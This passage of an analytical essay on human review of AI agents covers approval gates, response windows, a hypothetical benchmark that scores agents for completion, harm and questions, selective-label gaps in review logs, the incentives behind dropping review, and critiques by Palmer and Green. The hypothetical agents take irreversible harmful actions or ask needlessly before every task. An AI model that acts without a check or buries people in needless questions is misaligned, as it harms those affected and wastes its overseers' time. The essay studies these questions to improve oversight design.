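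*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) audits open-source software projects, where volunteers increasingly receive code written by AI agents. Of the projects audited, 98% had testing requirements or evidence of testing, and 58% had instructions for agents. Only 14% had anything to support the people reviewing AI contributions, and 10% classified contributions by risk. The audit doesn't measure how much time reviewers have, and a project without written guidance may still review every contribution carefully.

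In a companion paper, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), Zietsman claims that none of nine regulated sectors requires AI governance documents to be complete in the way that aviation requires of software specifications. The paper gives detailed evidence only for aviation. It argues that if the strictest sector lacks such a requirement, the others must lack it too, but a less technical sector could have adopted one for its own reasons. The paper also makes a more useful proposal, that these documents should list the changes that make them invalid. A pre-authorised envelope needs the same kind of expiry condition.

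### Benchmarks that reward completion

A benchmark can discourage waiting even if its designers never considered whether agents should wait. Suppose it gives three AI agents the same 100 office tasks. Twenty involve an irreversible action, such as deleting files or paying a supplier, and in five of those the instructions are out of date and the action would do harm. One agent acts immediately, one asks a person before each irreversible action, and one asks before every task. The person takes ten minutes to answer each time and is always right.

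| Result | Acts immediately | Asks before irreversible actions | Asks before everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Average time per task | 2 min | 4 min | 12 min |
| Harmful actions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Score for completion alone | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Score that counts harm and questions | 45 | 96 | 80 |

The final row gives one point for each correct action or correct stop, and subtracts ten for each harmful action and 0.2 for each question. This reverses the ranking by completion and speed, which put the agent that did all the damage first. If the benchmark had nobody to answer questions, completion would fall to 80 tasks for the cautious agent and to zero for the agent that asks about everything.

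The penalty for questions matters too, because without it the two agents that ask would tie at 100, although one interrupts people five times as often. The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but the ranking doesn't depend on a huge penalty for harm. Even if correct stops earned no points, the agent that asks only about irreversible actions would score 91 and beat the one that never asks, as long as the penalty for each harmful action was more than 0.8 points.

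Some existing tests measure more than task completion. Koch cites Agent-SafetyBench, in which no agent had a safety score above 60%, and WebGuard, in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may do better. An agent that recognises a risky action is better able to ask about it, but these scores don't measure whether it would ask, or wait for the answer.

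Stopping harmful actions doesn't always reduce task completion, either. Koch also cites ToolSafe, a system that checks each step an agent takes. On average, it cut harmful actions under attack by 65%, and agents completed about 10% more of the legitimate tasks. The checks were automated, so agents didn't have to wait for a person to respond.

Koch recommends measuring how many harmful actions a control stops and how many harmless ones it blocks, as well as the delay, unfinished tasks and extra reviewer work it causes. A benchmark built this way could credit a useful pause without rewarding an agent that asks about everything. The paper doesn't test these measures.

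Older fields already test the pause. Nuclear plants time their crews' responses, and researchers time drivers taking over from automated cars. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested whether people used an approval gate well, not whether an agent knew when to ask. So the claim that tests discourage waiting is an inference from how completion scores work. It applies to any benchmark that scores only completion and speed, but it doesn't show how common those benchmarks are.

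### Data without the stopped actions

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 10,000 actions in a month. The system holds 200 of them for review, and the reviewers stop 120 and release 80. The log of executed actions then has 9,880 entries and omits the 120 stopped actions.

If the company trains a model on this log to replace the reviewers, the training data will contain no stopped actions, so the model can fit it perfectly by approving everything. Even if the company tested that model on all 10,000 proposals, its decisions would match what happened 98.8% of the time, although it would approve every action the reviewers stopped.

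Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Bail is a common example. A court can learn whether a defendant commits a crime while on bail only if a judge releases her, so the data contain no such outcome for defendants who are kept in jail.

The problem also makes software look safer than it is. Suppose 90 of the 120 stopped actions would have done harm, and 42 other harmful actions went ahead. The error rate in the log would be 0.43%, but the agents' real error rate would be 1.32%. If a manager removed the window because errors looked rare, harmful actions would rise from 42 to 132 a month.

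Adding the 120 stopped actions to the log would help, but it would not show which stops were right. The company could investigate some of them, for example by phoning a supplier to check an account number. It could also let a random sample go ahead and see what happened. But if it released 12 of the 120, about nine would do harm, so releasing a sample is reasonable only for actions that are easy to undo.

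If a reviewer cancels a fraud suspension, the shop stays open and the company can see whether fraud follows. But nobody learns what the shop would have done if she lets the suspension proceed. A company therefore has to work out which outcomes it can't observe after each decision before it can use its log to judge the response window.

Public records of AI failures have a similar gap, because an action that somebody stopped in time seldom makes the news. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from a public database. People outside the organisation, such as journalists and users, had detected 456 of them, or 95%. The database would look the same if organisations had quietly stopped another 9,000 harmful actions, so these figures don't show that organisations catch only 5% of their own mistakes. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that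 the database probably underrepresents problems that organisations resolve internally.

The study also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. Part of this difference arises because the automated coding used the method of detection as one of its signs of compliance. The rest may reflect better-run organisations rather than an effect of internal monitoring, and only 24 incidents were internally detected.

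### Who pays for the delay

An organisation pays for a response window every day, while the harm it prevents is often rare and falls on someone else. The payment company's earlier figures show how large this difference can be if the software flags 100 shops a day and the company bears only 10% of the harm from wrongful suspensions, through complaints and compensation.

| Daily effect of the window | Everyone | Company only |
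|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions prevented | +$60,000 | +$6,000 |
| Correct suspensions cancelled by mistake | −$9,800 | −$9,800 |
| Cost of delay | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Net | +$35,200 | −$18,800 |

The company would save money by removing the window, even though the window benefits the company and its customers combined. The company would have to bear about 41% of the harm from wrongful suspensions for the window to be worth keeping. A rule requiring full compensation would achieve this without setting a window length.

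Disastrous proposals are also rare. If an agent makes one about once in 1,000 working days, a manager who stays in the job for 500 has a 61% chance of never seeing one. But she sees the delay every day, and might reasonably conclude from her own experience that the response window is useless.

Penalties can change the calculation, but they may be too small. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and costs $20, an employer that considered only this penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless its chance of being caught each time was at least 4%. The law also allows other remedies, including punitive damages, which could make a violation much more expensive. Once an investigator or prosecutor shows that an employer used an automated system, the law puts the burden of proof on the employer, which gives employers a good reason to keep records.

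According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages. The final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A worker who suspects that nobody checked her dismissal therefore depends on an official to pursue the case.

This account of incentives is plausible, but it is an inference. If it is right, response windows should be more common where the operator bears the harm, and should become more common when liability rises. Testing that would require comparable data from many organisations. Other explanations could also be true. Some companies may never have measured how long a review takes, and others may have dropped the window because it cost more than it saved.

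### The case against more review

Palmer, who works in cyber security, argues that policymakers already prescribe human review too often. He compares such review to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Reviewing every decision before it takes effect would similarly hold AI to human speed. He concedes that the formal requirements cover only a narrow class of significant decisions, but says the expectation of review spreads into procurement standards and company policies.

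Reviewing every decision can take far more staff than reviewing only those that could seriously affect someone. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes four minutes to review, the organisation needs 84 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If only 1% of the decisions could seriously affect someone, one person could review those in less than seven hours.

Palmer would rely on testing before deployment, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it goes wrong. A circuit breaker may come too late for the first few people harmed. Palmer partly accepts this, since he would keep human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. He and the Global Privacy Assembly disagree mostly about how large that class should be, and he argues the point by analogy rather than with data.

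According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects approval thresholds for AI agents to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data. The ICO accepts that notifications and approval steps may add "friction" for users, but suggests this may be necessary for people to understand what an agent is doing.

California's law shows how the objection can narrow a requirement. The governor vetoed an earlier version in 2025 (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He agreed that automated systems could harm workers, but called the bill's restrictions "overly broad" and objected to requiring notice even for harmless tools. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that version covered almost every employment decision, including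 hiring and promotion, and usually required notice before employers used a system. The 2026 law keeps human review for discipline and dismissal, where a mistake can cost workers their income.

Green objects instead that people are bad at reviewing algorithms' output. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. But child welfare staff in one US county did correct many of an algorithm's errors. Still, if reviewers can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, giving them more time may only delay the same mistakes.

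Green would require an agency to do three things before using an algorithm: justify it in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The evidence would need to come from realistic conditions, including the time reviewers would have in practice. Green doesn't conclude from the failures of human oversight that governments should let algorithms decide alone.
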